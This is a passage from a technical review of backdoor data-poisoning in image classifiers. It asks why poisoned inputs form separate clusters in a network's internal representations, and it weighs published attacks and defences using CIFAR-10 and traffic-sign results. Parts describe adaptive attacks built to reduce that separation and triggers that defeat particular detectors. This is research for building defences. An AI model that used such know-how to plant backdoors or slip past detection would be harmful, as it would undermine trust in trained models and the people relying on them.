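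In the later results on traffic signs, SCAn, SPECTRE and Activation Clustering removed none of the source-specific backdoor's poisoned inputs, but the spectral-signature method removed 97.5% of them. That method removes the same number of images from every class and discarded 17.8% of the clean images, so part of its success may come from removing a large share of the target class. The poisoned inputs probably still stood out, but less clearly than on CIFAR-10.

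### Why a less reliable trigger does not settle the question

Qi and colleagues reduced the separation by changing the poisoned data so that the trigger predicted the target class less reliably. After this change, a strong trigger signal increases the training loss, and the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The separation should therefore shrink under both explanations.

The same difficulty affects another of their observations. The poisoned inputs became easier to detect again when there were many more of them. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning a strong signal despite the change, but more examples also make a separate rule easier to learn.

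A controlled experiment would vary the strength of the signal and the role of the content independently, while keeping the trigger, the network and the number of triggered training images the same. One comparison would vary the role of the content by making the label of a triggered image depend either on the trigger alone or on the trigger and content together. Both rules would be predictable, so the network could be equally confident in either case. The other comparison would vary the strength of the signal. The trigger alone would determine the label, and the experimenter would hold the margin of triggered images either low or high.

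If excess strength causes the cluster, the separation should change with the margin, whereas if a separate rule causes it, the separation should fall when the image content matters. In each case, the other factor should have little effect. The experimenter would have to measure the margins in every condition, because a rule that involves content could also produce a weaker signal. The triggered images should also come from the same source classes throughout, since images from nine classes are more spread out than images from one.

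The existing source-specific results approximate only half of this experiment. The attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 96.5% of triggered images from the source class, so its signal was strong enough for those images, but the success rate doesn't measure the margin. The attack also used a different trigger from BadNet and Blend, and that alone could change the separation.

### Backdoors whose answer depends on the true class

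In the usual all-to-all backdoor, the model labels a triggered image as the class after the true one. With three classes, it might label dogs as birds, birds as lorries and lorries as dogs, so a model that ignored the rest of the image could not reliably choose the intended label.

A constant trigger signal in the latent representation fails too. If the trigger moved every representation by the same vector, it would add fixed amounts d, b and l to the logits for "dog", "bird" and "lorry". Suppose each true class leads the next one by 5 without the trigger. The backdoor then requires

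b − d > 5

l − b > 5

d − l > 5

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 15, so no values of d, b and l satisfy all three conditions. The same argument works for any number of classes in a cycle and for any positive leads. An all-to-all backdoor therefore needs a displacement that depends on the image's content by the last layer.

The trigger may still have a nearly constant effect in earlier layers, and later layers can combine that effect with the image's content. Li and colleagues also designed their correction for all-to-all attacks and tested it on them, using a separate correction for each target class.

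*FLARE* compared all-to-all backdoors with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and poisoning 10% of the images. During the first ten epochs, the success rate of ordinary backdoors quickly approached 100%, while that of all-to-all backdoors stayed below the accuracy on clean images. This is expected, because an all-to-all backdoor requires the model to output the class after the true one, which it cannot do until it can recognise the true class.

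The trained models also responded to different parts of the image. *FLARE* used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that most influence an answer, and added up the values. In its examples, the total was 508 for a clean image and 174 for an image with an ordinary BadNet trigger, where the marked region was concentrated around the patch. For the all-to-all versions of BadNet and the warping attack, the marked regions shifted towards the image content, and the totals were slightly above the clean image's.

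Disturbing the image or the weights gave a similar result. The model kept its answer for ordinary BadNet images with almost unchanged confidence, but its confidence for all-to-all images dropped by nearly the maximum possible amount. Both findings show that all-to-all backdoors depend on image content and that ordinary BadNet triggers dominate the output. However, either a strong signal or a separate rule would produce that dominance.

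The poisoned inputs of the all-to-all BadNet attack separated from clean images in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10 of 18, but much less in deeper ones. Poisoned inputs from the warping attack hardly separated in most layers.

*Setting the Trap* (2023) offers a possible reason for the early separation. It trained small classifiers on features from five depths of a frozen VGG network pretrained on ordinary images. Features from the lower layers were enough to detect a white square or a black line, but not to perform the main task. A network can therefore make a simple trigger easy to detect before it has identified the object, and without learning a special signal for the trigger. An all-to-all backdoor could detect the patch in the early layers and combine it with the class in the later ones. A slight warp has no such simple local pattern, which may be why it did not separate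 early.

The evidence that separation disappears in the last hidden layer is weaker than it looks. Activation Clustering, which examines that layer, flagged 99.54% of the poisoned inputs for the ordinary BadNet attack. For the all-to-all version, it flagged only 2 of 5,000 poisoned inputs (0.04%), but 10.02% of the 45,000 benign images. Every label covers benign and poisoned images in roughly the same proportions, so a grouping unrelated to the poisoning should have flagged about 10% of the poisoned inputs too, or about 500. For the other six all-to-all attacks, the method flagged no poisoned inputs and about 10% of benign images.

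One label has about 4,500 genuine images, so the detector probably separated the genuine images under that label from the poisoned ones but flagged the genuine group. If so, the poisoned inputs still formed a separate cluster in the last hidden layer. The t-SNE plots may have hidden this if they showed all ten classes at once, because the differences between classes are large in deep layers.

All-to-all backdoors are harder to learn, but combining the trigger with the image's content may account for little of the difficulty. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with ten different triggers at once and averaged the success rates over the triggers and four networks.

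| Poisoned inputs per trigger | One target class | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% |

With ten poisoned inputs per trigger, an all-to-all attack has on average one example for each of its ten pairs of true and target class. With 500 per trigger, it has about 50 examples per pair and succeeds on 88.0% of images, compared with 82.9% for a single-target trigger with 50 examples. The number of examples per answer could therefore explain most of the difference between the two attacks. If so, the networks learned ten separate associations rather than the general rule "one class further". The comparison is imperfect because 500 examples also give the network ten times as many chances to learn the trigger itself.

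The number of classes has a similar effect in *FLARE*'s experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. All-to-all attacks succeeded on only 23% to 49% of triggered images, while attacks with one target class succeeded on at least 96%.

In t-SNE plots from the same multi-trigger experiment, triggered images formed clusters when they shared one target class, but formed no meaningful clusters in the all-to-all case. The colours mark the ten triggers. In an all-to-all attack, the model gives images with the same trigger ten different labels, so a network that arranges its last layer by label would scatter them. They could still lie apart from genuine images with the same label, but the plots don't show that comparison.

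## Whether the trigger rule is learned independently of the main task

The separate-rule explanation assumes that a network learns the trigger independently, or almost independently, of the features that the main task uses. Independence could mean that the network learns the two tasks at different speeds, that a training step for one task doesn't disturb the other, or that the network could learn the trigger without the main task. It could also mean that poisoned inputs form a separate cluster because of their labels alone, whatever the trigger looks like. A network could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so each needs its own evidence.

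### Learning speed

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 defence, relies on the observation that the loss on poisoned inputs falls first. It isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest losses and treats them as suspect. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) traces several later defences to the same observation.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, found that networks learned the backdoor faster than the main task. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 13 attacks. After 10 epochs, the attacks succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered images, while the networks classified only 68% to 82% of clean images correctly. After 100 epochs, clean accuracy was between 90% and 94%.

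The comparison favours the backdoor, because recognising one pattern is easier than telling ten classes apart. A network may learn the easiest part of the main task as quickly as it learns the trigger. Learning the trigger also did not consistently lower accuracy on the main task, since a network trained without poison reached 78% after 10 epochs, within the range of the backdoored networks.

In an appendix to their work on latent separability, Qi and colleagues applied Anti-Backdoor Learning to their own poisoned data and reported its precision, the share of isolated images that were poisoned. Precision was 4.2% for BadNet and 0.4% for Blend (the table gives no unit, but a precision of 4.2 can only be a percentage). The defence isolates 500 of the 50,000 training images, so it found about 21 of the 150 poisoned images for BadNet and about 2 for Blend. A random choice of 500 images would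 contain 1.5 poisoned ones on average, so the BadNet result is 14 times better than chance and the Blend result is close to chance. Because there were only 150 poisoned images to find, even a perfect method would have had a precision of 30%.

Poisoned inputs do not always have the lowest losses, but the network could still learn them early. For example, if every poisoned input has a loss of 0.05 and 2% of the clean images (about 1,000) have a lower loss, then the 500 images with the lowest losses include no poisoned inputs. Yet the network fits the poisoned inputs better than 98% of the clean images. Anti-Backdoor Learning also modifies the loss so that training raises an image's loss again once it falls below a set value. Its ranking of images by loss therefore doesn't directly show how fast an ordinary network learns each one.

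The number of poisoned inputs probably explains part of the disagreement. A batch of 128 images contains 0.4 poisoned inputs on average at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and 13 at a rate of 10%, so the network trains on poisoned inputs about 33 times as often per epoch at the higher rate. Zhao and Wressnegger used a rate of 10% and found low losses for most of Blend's poisoned inputs, though some clean images had losses just as low.

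Fast learning does not favour either explanation, because the patch is an equally reliable clue whether the network adds a strong signal to the content or ignores the content.

### The angle between the gradients

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, the vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the two tasks pull the weights in different directions. They computed the average gradient for a batch of clean inputs, g(clean), and for a batch of backdoored inputs, g(backdoor). Their orthogonality score is the angle

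arccos( g(clean) · g(backdoor) / (‖g(clean)‖ ‖g(backdoor)‖) )

At 90 degrees, a very short step for the main task leaves the backdoor loss unchanged. At a smaller angle, the step also reduces the backdoor loss, and at a larger angle, the step increases it. The cosine of the angle gives the size of this effect relative to the step of the same length that most reduces the backdoor loss. A step for the main task achieves 19% of that reduction at 79 degrees and 73% at 43 degrees.

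The table lists the angles in order of size after 100 epochs. It also gives the linearity score, which measures how linearly the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to small changes.

| Attack | Kind of trigger | Angle after 10 epochs | Angle after 100 epochs | Linearity after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 72.4° | 78.8° | 0.99 |
| TrojanNN | patch | 67.5° | 75.2° | 1.00 |
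| Dynamic | patch | 67.6° | 73.8° | 0.99 |
| Lira | invisible pattern | 62.4° | 72.8° | 1.00 |
| Blend | blended picture | 60.8° | 72.6° | 1.00 |
| SIG | blended waves | 59.2° | 72.2° | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | patch that varies by image | 60.6° | 70.7° | 0.99 |
| Invisible | invisible pattern | 62.4° | 70.0° | 1.00 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 62.3° | 65.4° | 0.82 |
| DFST | image filter | 58.9° | 64.5° | 0.79 |
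| Instagram | image filter | 63.5° | 62.4° | 0.82 |
| Reflection | blended reflection | 54.5° | 61.0° | 0.88 |
| Composite | features of ordinary classes | 40.0° | 43.0° | 0.68 |
| None (clean model) | none | 31.1° | 42.3° | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues count gradients about 70 degrees apart as orthogonal in a deep network. Seven attacks reach this angle after 100 epochs, and Invisible falls 0.04 degrees short. This standard is loose, because a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, and the angle between two random directions in a space that large typically differs from 90 degrees by only about 0.02 degrees. Even BadNets' gradients therefore overlap far more than random directions would.

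The Composite attack differs most from the others. Its trigger combines features from ordinary classes, so the network needs main-task features to recognise it, and the angle is almost the same as for a clean model. Reflection, the two filters and WaNet also have angles clearly below 70 degrees. Zhang and colleagues say that all six attacks with linearity below 0.9 have angles below 65 degrees, but their table lists SIG at 72.2 and WaNet at 65.4.

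After 10 epochs, when the networks had already learned the backdoors, only BadNets had an angle above 70 degrees. The angle later increased for every attack except Instagram, but it also increased by 11 degrees in the clean model, so much of the increase may come from training in general.

Nearly perpendicular gradients also occur in a model that always adds the trigger's effect to the content's. In a linear model, the gradient for one example is its input multiplied by a number. If a dog image's features have length 1 and a patch at right angles to them has length 5, the gradient for the clean dog labelled "dog" and the gradient for the patched dog labelled "bird" form an angle of 101 degrees. Without the patch, the angle would be 180 degrees. A larger patch brings it closer to 90 degrees, although the model still uses the content.

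### What changes the angle

Zhang and colleagues also changed the attacks while keeping three of the triggers. In one experiment, they softened the labels of poisoned inputs so that training aimed for a lower probability of the target class. In another, they made the trigger work on only one source class, using three pairs of source and target classes.

| Trigger | Ordinary attack | Softened labels | One source class |
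|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.6° | 66.4° | 46.9° to 50.3° |
| Blend | 78.6° | 62.6° | 50.0° to 52.2° |
| WaNet | 73.8° | 67.4° | 50.0° to 53.3° |

The large drop for source-specific backdoors would be expected if the network's response to the trigger depended on the image's content. It is the best evidence here that ordinary backdoors use the main-task features less. However, the triggered images in this attack also have less varied content, which could change the angle by itself.

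Softened labels reduced the average probability of the target class from 0.99 to between 0.68 and 0.69. If only two classes matter, the margin fell from about 4.6 to about 0.8. The attacks still succeeded on at least 98.9% of triggered images, and the trigger alone still determined the label, but the angle became smaller. The angle therefore seems to depend partly on the strength of the trigger signal, not only on how unrelated the two tasks are.

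These differences are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables disagree on some angles. At a poisoning rate of 10%, another table gives 59.8 degrees instead of 73.8 for an ordinary WaNet trigger, and 72.8 instead of 78.6 for Blend. The patch values agree to within 0.4 degrees, so the patch's decrease of 12 degrees is more convincing than WaNet's decrease of 6. Changing the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% moved the angle by less than 4 degrees for each trigger.

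Silhouette scores for the models with softened labels could show whether the cluster persists when the signal is weaker. The angles do not show this.

### Whether later training disturbs the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues treat backdoor training as two tasks in sequence, with the backdoor first and the main task second. Let θ(b) be the weights after the network has learned the backdoor, and θ(c) the weights after it has also learned the main task. If the weights change little enough for a linear approximation, the output f for a poisoned input x changes to

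f(x, θ(c)) = f(x, θ(b)) + ∇f(x, θ(b)) · (θ(c) − θ(b))

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Their theorem assumes that this gradient is perpendicular to the change in the weights for every poisoned input. The last term is then zero, so learning the main task leaves the backdoor exactly as it was.

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, which the measured angles do not establish. The angles compare average gradients of the loss, but the theorem requires each input's output to stay the same. If the last term is +1 for half of the poisoned inputs and −1 for the other half, its average is zero even though every output changes.

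A second theorem drops the assumption and shows that, for a squared loss, the backdoor loss after training on the main task is at most twice the loss before it plus twice the mean squared change in the outputs. That change is small if the gradients for clean and poisoned inputs overlap little. The published derivation requires at least as many training outputs as weights, but CIFAR-10 provides only 500,000 outputs (ten per image) for 11.2 million weights. The bound still holds because the standard solution for networks with more weights than data, the smallest weight change that fits the data, leads to the same expression.

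A direct experiment provides better evidence than the theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on data poisoned with BadNets for 10 epochs, then on clean data alone for 100 epochs. After this clean training, the attack success rate was still 100%, and clean accuracy was 91%, compared with 94% when both kinds of data were present throughout.

However, clean images never contain the trigger, so no training step directly penalised the response to it. A strong signal added to the content would therefore survive, just as a separate rule would. In the earlier toy model, for example, nothing in the clean images would push the trigger weight k to change.

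### Linear decision regions

To compute the linearity score, Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed to the network's activity on poisoned inputs. They kept the top 3%, added random noise to the inputs of this smaller network, and fitted a linear regression from the changes in its inputs to the changes in its outputs. The score is the share of the variation that the regression explains, so 1 means a perfectly linear response.

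A ReLU neuron passes its input through unchanged only while the input is positive. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a neuron with an input of 10 almost never drops to zero, so it responds linearly. With an input of 0.5, the noise pushes the input below zero 31% of the time. Choosing the most active neurons therefore favours a high score, and so does a strong trigger signal, whether or not the network also uses the content.

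Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate backdoor from clean behaviour, and they connect this with an account in *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022). Their formal argument assumes the high measured linearity, so it adds no independent support. A flat boundary is also compatible with every case in the toy model, where D = u + kv changes sign along a straight line.

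Zhang and colleagues expect high linearity to go with clear latent separation, but their detection results only loosely match this. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering found all poisoned inputs for SIG, Instagram, DFST and WaNet, whose linearity is between 0.77 and 0.82, but none for Dynamic, whose linearity is 0.99. SPECTRE found 80% of poisoned inputs even for Composite, which scores lowest on both angle and linearity. A detector can fail because of its own limitations, but these successes show that poisoned inputs can form a detectable group without high linearity.

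### How different the two tasks are

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, define the difference between two tasks without looking inside a network. A task is a probability distribution P over pairs of an input x and a label y. The distance between P and another task Q is

d(P, Q) = max over h of [average of h(x, y) under P − average of h(x, y) under Q]

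where h can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if a perfect judge could always tell which task an example came from. Tang and colleagues compared the ordinary task with a version that also contains triggered inputs, and rescaled the distance so that attacks on different source classes are comparable.

With 500 poisoned inputs, the rescaled distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.98 for BadNet, 0.99 for SIG and 1.00 for Composite, all close to the maximum. By this measure, Composite is as different from the main task as possible, even though its gradients overlapped with the main task's more than those of any other attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

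Composite triggers mix two pictures into one, which rarely happens in ordinary data. Tang and colleagues estimate that these mixtures are about 60 million times rarer than the corresponding clean images, compared with about 400 times for BadNet's patched images. The distance is therefore large even if the network recognises the mixtures with exactly the features it uses for the main task. All the attacks compared also had a single source class, so a distance near the maximum does not imply that the trigger rule ignores content.

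During training, an attack called WB makes the latent representations of triggered and clean inputs more similar. Its distance was 0.67 with 500 poisoned inputs and 0.18 with about 25, but in the second case the attack succeeded on only 7.7% of triggered images. A small distance is unsurprising there, because a backdoor that rarely works leaves the model's answers almost unchanged.

A better counterexample is TSA, an attack designed by Tang and colleagues, which had a distance of 0.37 and a success rate of 99.9%. TSA chooses triggers that move an image close to a clean model's decision boundary but leave it in its true class, then adjusts them so that a network can learn them easily. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly without making the two tasks very different, at least when the attacker controls training.

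### Training with the main task disrupted

A separate rule should survive if the network can no longer do the main task. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, use this idea to find poisoned inputs. Their method, confusion training, starts from a network that has already learned the poisoned data. At each step, it combines a batch of the poisoned data with a batch of trusted clean images that have random wrong labels:

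loss = [loss on poisoned data + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled clean images] / λ

Because λ is greater than 2, the mislabelled images count for more. The method draws new wrong labels at every step to prevent the network from memorising them. A dog image may have the label "lorry" at one step and "ship" at the next, but never "dog". The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so nothing contradicts the association between the patch and "bird".

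After training, the method flags every training image whose label the network still predicts. After each of several rounds, it discards the images with the highest losses, so the share of poisoned inputs increases. It is applied only to classes that a separate cluster analysis marks as suspicious.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method found 96.0% to 100% of the poisoned inputs across 11 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean images. On the GTSRB traffic signs, it found at least 94.2% of the poisoned inputs across nine attacks. The attacks included the two adaptive ones that reduce latent separation. On one of these, Adaptive-Patch, the method found 96.0% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 inputs, while Activation Clustering found none.

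In the CL and SIG attacks, poisoned images keep their correct labels, so both the image content and the trigger indicate the target class. The confused network still assigned all of these images to the target class but classified few clean images correctly, so it must have used the trigger or memorised the individual images.

This experiment comes closest to a causal test of the separate-rule explanation, but it has gaps. The network learned the backdoor together with the main task before the disruption, so the result shows that the backdoor survives without the main task, but not that it can develop without it. The method also counts poisoned training images rather than new images with the trigger. The later rounds contain relatively few clean images, which makes the poisoned ones easier to memorise. Measuring the confused network's attack success rate on test images would show whether it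 had only memorised them.

The disruption may also have been incomplete. For Adaptive-Blend, the method wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean images, or about 1,750. If all of these came from the target class, the network still recognised roughly a third of that class. Random labels mainly destroy the connection between features and answers, so the earlier layers may still detect features such as ears and wheels, which the backdoor could use.

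The source-specific attack TaCT illustrates the problem, because the trained network has to use some of the image's content as well as the trigger. The confused network still gave the attacker's label for 100% of its poisoned inputs. It may have kept enough features to recognise the source class, or it may have switched to the simpler rule "a patch means bird". If it also began to label triggered training images of other classes "bird", then it switched.

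The backdoor's survival alone also fits the strong-signal explanation, which predicts a weaker signal rather than no backdoor. If a patched dog image normally starts with the "dog" logit 5 above the "bird" logit, raising the probability of "bird" to 99% takes a shift of about 9.6, assuming only those two classes matter. Confusion training gives dog images each of the nine wrong labels equally often. If the network learns this pattern perfectly, "bird" starts level with the eight other wrong classes and "dog" has almost no probability, so reaching 99% takes a shift of only about 6.7. A strong signal that grew to override content should therefore shrink when training continues without reliable content, though training may do little to reduce a signal the network has already learned. The detection rates reported by Qi and colleagues don't measure the size of the shift.

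Confusion training fails against the trigger of an attack called Narcissus, according to the abstract of a competing method, republished as Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026). Narcissus optimises its trigger to point towards the target class, so the trigger may depend on features that confusion training's random labels disrupt. If that explains the failure, a trigger that resembles ordinary features is not learned independently of the main task, even though a plain patch is.

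The same work on confusion training suggests that network size affects latent separation. Under the Adaptive-Blend attack, poisoned inputs separated much more clearly in a standard ResNet-18 than in a small ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights. A larger network has more room to represent two tasks separately, but it could also produce a stronger trigger signal. The comparison relies on t-SNE plots, so it doesn't establish how much wider the gap was.

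### Training a network towards the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's defence, HARVEY, avoids starting from a network that already has the backdoor. It first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and selects the half of the training images with the lowest losses. It then trains a new network from random weights on the selected images for 10 epochs. Next, it makes one pass over the remaining images, which are mostly clean, and increases the loss to push the network away from their correct answers. It uses this network to select images again and repeats the procedure. The results stabilise after about ten rounds.

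The new network learns the backdoor without becoming a good classifier, which supports the claim that learning the backdoor doesn't require learning the whole main task. But the network doesn't learn the backdoor from the trigger alone. When 10% of the images are poisoned, the first round's selection is at least 80% clean, even if it includes every poisoned image. Later rounds also keep some images of every class. Because the method selects images with low losses, it works best for triggers that the network learns quickly anyway.

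The last of these networks also had low losses on most genuine images of the target class, so it had learned more than the rule "a patch means bird". It may still have recognised birds, or it may have tended to output "bird" for any image. To recover the genuine birds, Zhao and Wressnegger went back to the first network, which had learned more of the main task and separated them better from the patched images. After the final training on the remaining images, the attack success rate was below 2% in the worst case.

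A cleaner experiment would train a new network on poisoned inputs and randomly labeled clean images, then test the trigger on new images. It would also have to compare the strength of the trigger signal with that in ordinary training.

### Representations learned without labels

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang and colleagues compared supervised with self-supervised representations of poisoned inputs. A self-supervised network learns without labels. One common method trains it to give two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, similar representations and to give other images different ones. Because this training doesn't use labels, it doesn't teach the network to associate a patch with birds.

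If poisoned inputs stop forming their own cluster in a network trained without labels, a conspicuous trigger is not enough by itself to produce the cluster. This result would not favour a separate rule over a strong signal, because both explanations depend on labels. Without them, the network has no label to predict with a shortcut and no source class to override.

How the cluster is defined also matters. Without labels, patched dogs would probably lie among the clean dogs and patched lorries among the clean lorries. They would still be separate from the genuine birds, the target class.

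The silhouette score could be misleadingly high even when the poisoned inputs form no cluster of their own. Suppose that two images of the same class are always 0.5 apart and two images of different classes are 1 apart. The poisoned inputs come equally from nine source classes and lie among the clean images of those classes. A poisoned input is then 0.94 from the other poisoned inputs on average and 1 from the birds, so its score is 0.06. Each genuine bird has a score of 0.5. With 5,000 genuine birds and 150 poisoned inputs, the overall average is 0.49, higher than BadNet's score in Qi and colleagues' supervised networks. It would be better to measure whether a patched dog lies closer to clean dogs or to patched images of other classes.

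The self-supervised training method could also affect the result. Random crops may cut off a trigger patch in the corner, which teaches the network to ignore it. The cluster could then disappear because of the crops rather than the missing labels, so the right comparison would be a supervised network trained with the same crops. By contrast, a faint trigger spread over the whole image survives every crop, and the network may use it to match two cropped copies of the same image. A cluster that persisted for this reason would show that labels are not always necessary.

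The experiment would be a more useful test of the strong-signal explanation if researchers also froze the self-supervised network and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned labels. If the trigger then worked on new images while the poisoned inputs still lay among their source classes, a small shift in the representation would be enough for a backdoor, as long as the last layer gave that shift a large weight. If the trigger failed, the network's earlier layers would have to learn from the labels before the trigger could control the answer.

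## Whether a trigger differs in kind from an ordinary feature

Both explanations of latent separation contrast the trigger with the semantic features that the main task uses. An experimenter who planted the trigger can easily draw this contrast. With data of unknown origin, someone has to decide which features belong to the task, and the data may not be enough to decide this.

### The argument from identical data

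*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* treats a trigger as just another feature of the data. Written out in steps, its argument is:

1. A feature is any property that some inputs have and others lack, so every trigger is a feature.
2. Natural data sets contain rare features that point to one class.
3. An attacker can plant a feature that looks natural, or exploit one that the data already contain.
4. The same data set can therefore arise with or without an attacker.
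5. A detector that works from the data alone gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.
6. Detecting a backdoor therefore requires an assumption about the natural data or about the attack.

Suppose that 50 of 5,000 cat photographs show a cat in a red bow tie, and that no other image in the data set shows a bow tie. A photographer may have dressed the cats, or an attacker may have edited the pictures. If both methods would give the same pixels and labels, the same training run produces the same network and the same latent representations. Whether the bow-tied cats form a separate cluster must therefore depend on properties of the data or the training, such as how rare the feature is or how reliably it predicts the label, and not on who added the bow ties.

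The paper supports the claim about natural-looking triggers with a similar example, in which computer-generated hats were pasted onto ImageNet cat images and the labels were left unchanged. Adding a hat to an image of another class then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Two further examples involve no tampering with the training data. A small picture of a tennis ball can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer". These two are less persuasive as backdoors because the feature is real evidence for the class, as antlers are for a deer.

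The argument is harder to apply to a patched dog labelled "bird", because the label contradicts the animal's shape. But detecting the contradiction requires assuming that most dog-shaped images have the right label and that the exceptions are suspicious. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence from 2021, relies on a similar assumption, that poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones. In the paper's comparison, it reduced the attack success rate to below 1% whenever the poisoned images had wrong labels or altered pixels. When they were ordinary images of the target class with a trigger added, the attacks still succeeded on 10% and 26% of images.

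Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may not be. Others assume that common features alone are enough for good accuracy, which is false if the task depends on rare ones. The argument does not show that these assumptions are usually wrong. Anyone who knows what photographs look like would be suspicious of a white square in the same corner of 150 of them, and that knowledge is the kind of assumption a detector needs, according to the argument.

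### Strength as the effect of one more training example

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Its definition of strength does not mention meaning. A feature is a function φ that gives 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest, and its support is the set of training examples for which φ is 1. The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k others with it. The average runs over many random subsets of the training data, and each example counts only for models that did not train on it. The strength at k is

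s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If dog images with the patch have an average margin of 2.00 in networks trained on 250 poisoned inputs and 2.03 in networks trained on 251, the trigger's strength at 250 is the difference, 0.03. An image of a rare dog breed also has a large effect on other images of that breed, whereas one more picture with grass changes little.

The formal assumption compares the backdoor with every other feature that has the same number p of supporting examples. At some fraction α of that number, the strength of the backdoor must exceed the strength of each competitor by at least δ:

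s(backdoor, αp) ≥ δ + s(other, αp)

The paper argues that a working backdoor raises the margin from a low value with no poisoned inputs to a high value with all p of them, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. But the strength may be large at a point other than αp, and a large strength is not necessarily the largest.

To measure strength directly, the paper put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. It then grouped the networks by how many poisoned images they had seen. The margins of poisoned images rose with that number, while those of clean images stayed level. But a random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, with a standard deviation of only 11, so the measurement covers a narrow range in which clean margins should hardly move even if poisoning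 does affect the main task.

Direct measurement also requires knowing which images are poisoned. To avoid this, the paper approximates the margin of each example z by a sum of weights, one for every training image in the subset. The weight of an image is its estimated effect on the margin of z. The strength of a feature is then approximately

average weight of images with the feature − average weight of images without it

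where z runs over the examples with the feature. If one poisoned image raises the margin of another by 0.02 on average and a clean image lowers it by 0.001, the strength is 0.021. The strongest feature thus corresponds to the set of images that help each other most.

### Detecting the strongest feature

Finding the best set exactly is intractable, so the detector uses a local search. It starts from 1,000 random sets for each of ten sizes between 10 and 5,120 and repeatedly swaps images to increase the total. Images that appear often in the resulting sets get high scores. The defence removes the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one experiment, and trains a new network on the rest.

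The table shows results for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Ranking accuracy is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The first ranking uses the true list of poisoned images to calculate each image's estimated strength, and the second uses only the search.

| Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | Success before | Ranking with list | Ranking by search | Success after removal |
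|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | 5% | 96.4% | 60.9% | 92.3% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong | 5% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 2.3% |
| Correct, pixels altered | 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Correct, pixels altered | 5% | 58.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| Correct | 5% | 26.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct | 10% | 50.6% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 3.4% |

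The removal worked in every case, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the 5,000 images it discarded were unpoisoned.

The high values in the fourth column show that poisoned images help other poisoned images more than they help clean ones. This is weaker than the assumption the paper uses them to support, because they don't rule out another set of images that help each other even more. The search is a better test because it has to find the poisoned images without a list of them, and its ranking accuracy falls to 74.4% for one of the attacks.

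Strength also does not always match attack success. In the fifth row, the trigger works on only 15.7% of test images, yet the ranking with the list is almost perfect. The poisoned images in that attack may help each other partly because they have altered pixels as well as a trigger.

### Where the assumption fails

The 60.9% in the second row is a clear failure. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images, enough that adding more no longer changed the margin, so the measured strength was essentially zero. When the paper used random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, the strength became visible and the ranking accuracy rose to 99.3%. The search result in the same row already uses these smaller subsets. Another attack with the same number of wrongly labelled images but a different trigger did not need smaller subsets. A defender who knows neither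 the trigger nor the poisoning rate has no obvious way to choose the right subset size.

The formal guarantee is fragile too. The paper proves that the poisoned images are the unique best set if the gap δ is large compared with the error in the estimated weights. But any set of p images counts as the support of some feature, including a set that replaces one poisoned image with a clean one. If poisoned images help only each other, and all equally, this swap lowers the strength by a fraction of about 2/p. With 750 poisoned images, δ can then be at most 0.3% of the backdoor's strength, so the guarantee holds only if the weight estimates are very accurate. A footnote suggests restricting the comparison to "valid" features, but that would require deciding which features are valid.

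A natural feature can also be the strongest. The detector would remove the bow-tied cats whether a photographer or an attacker added the bow ties, and it might remove images of a rare dog breed. The paper accepts this consequence and argues that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger. That position is reasonable if the goal is to keep any feature from having too much influence, but less so if the model is meant to recognise the rare breed.

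### Strength in training and displacement in the network

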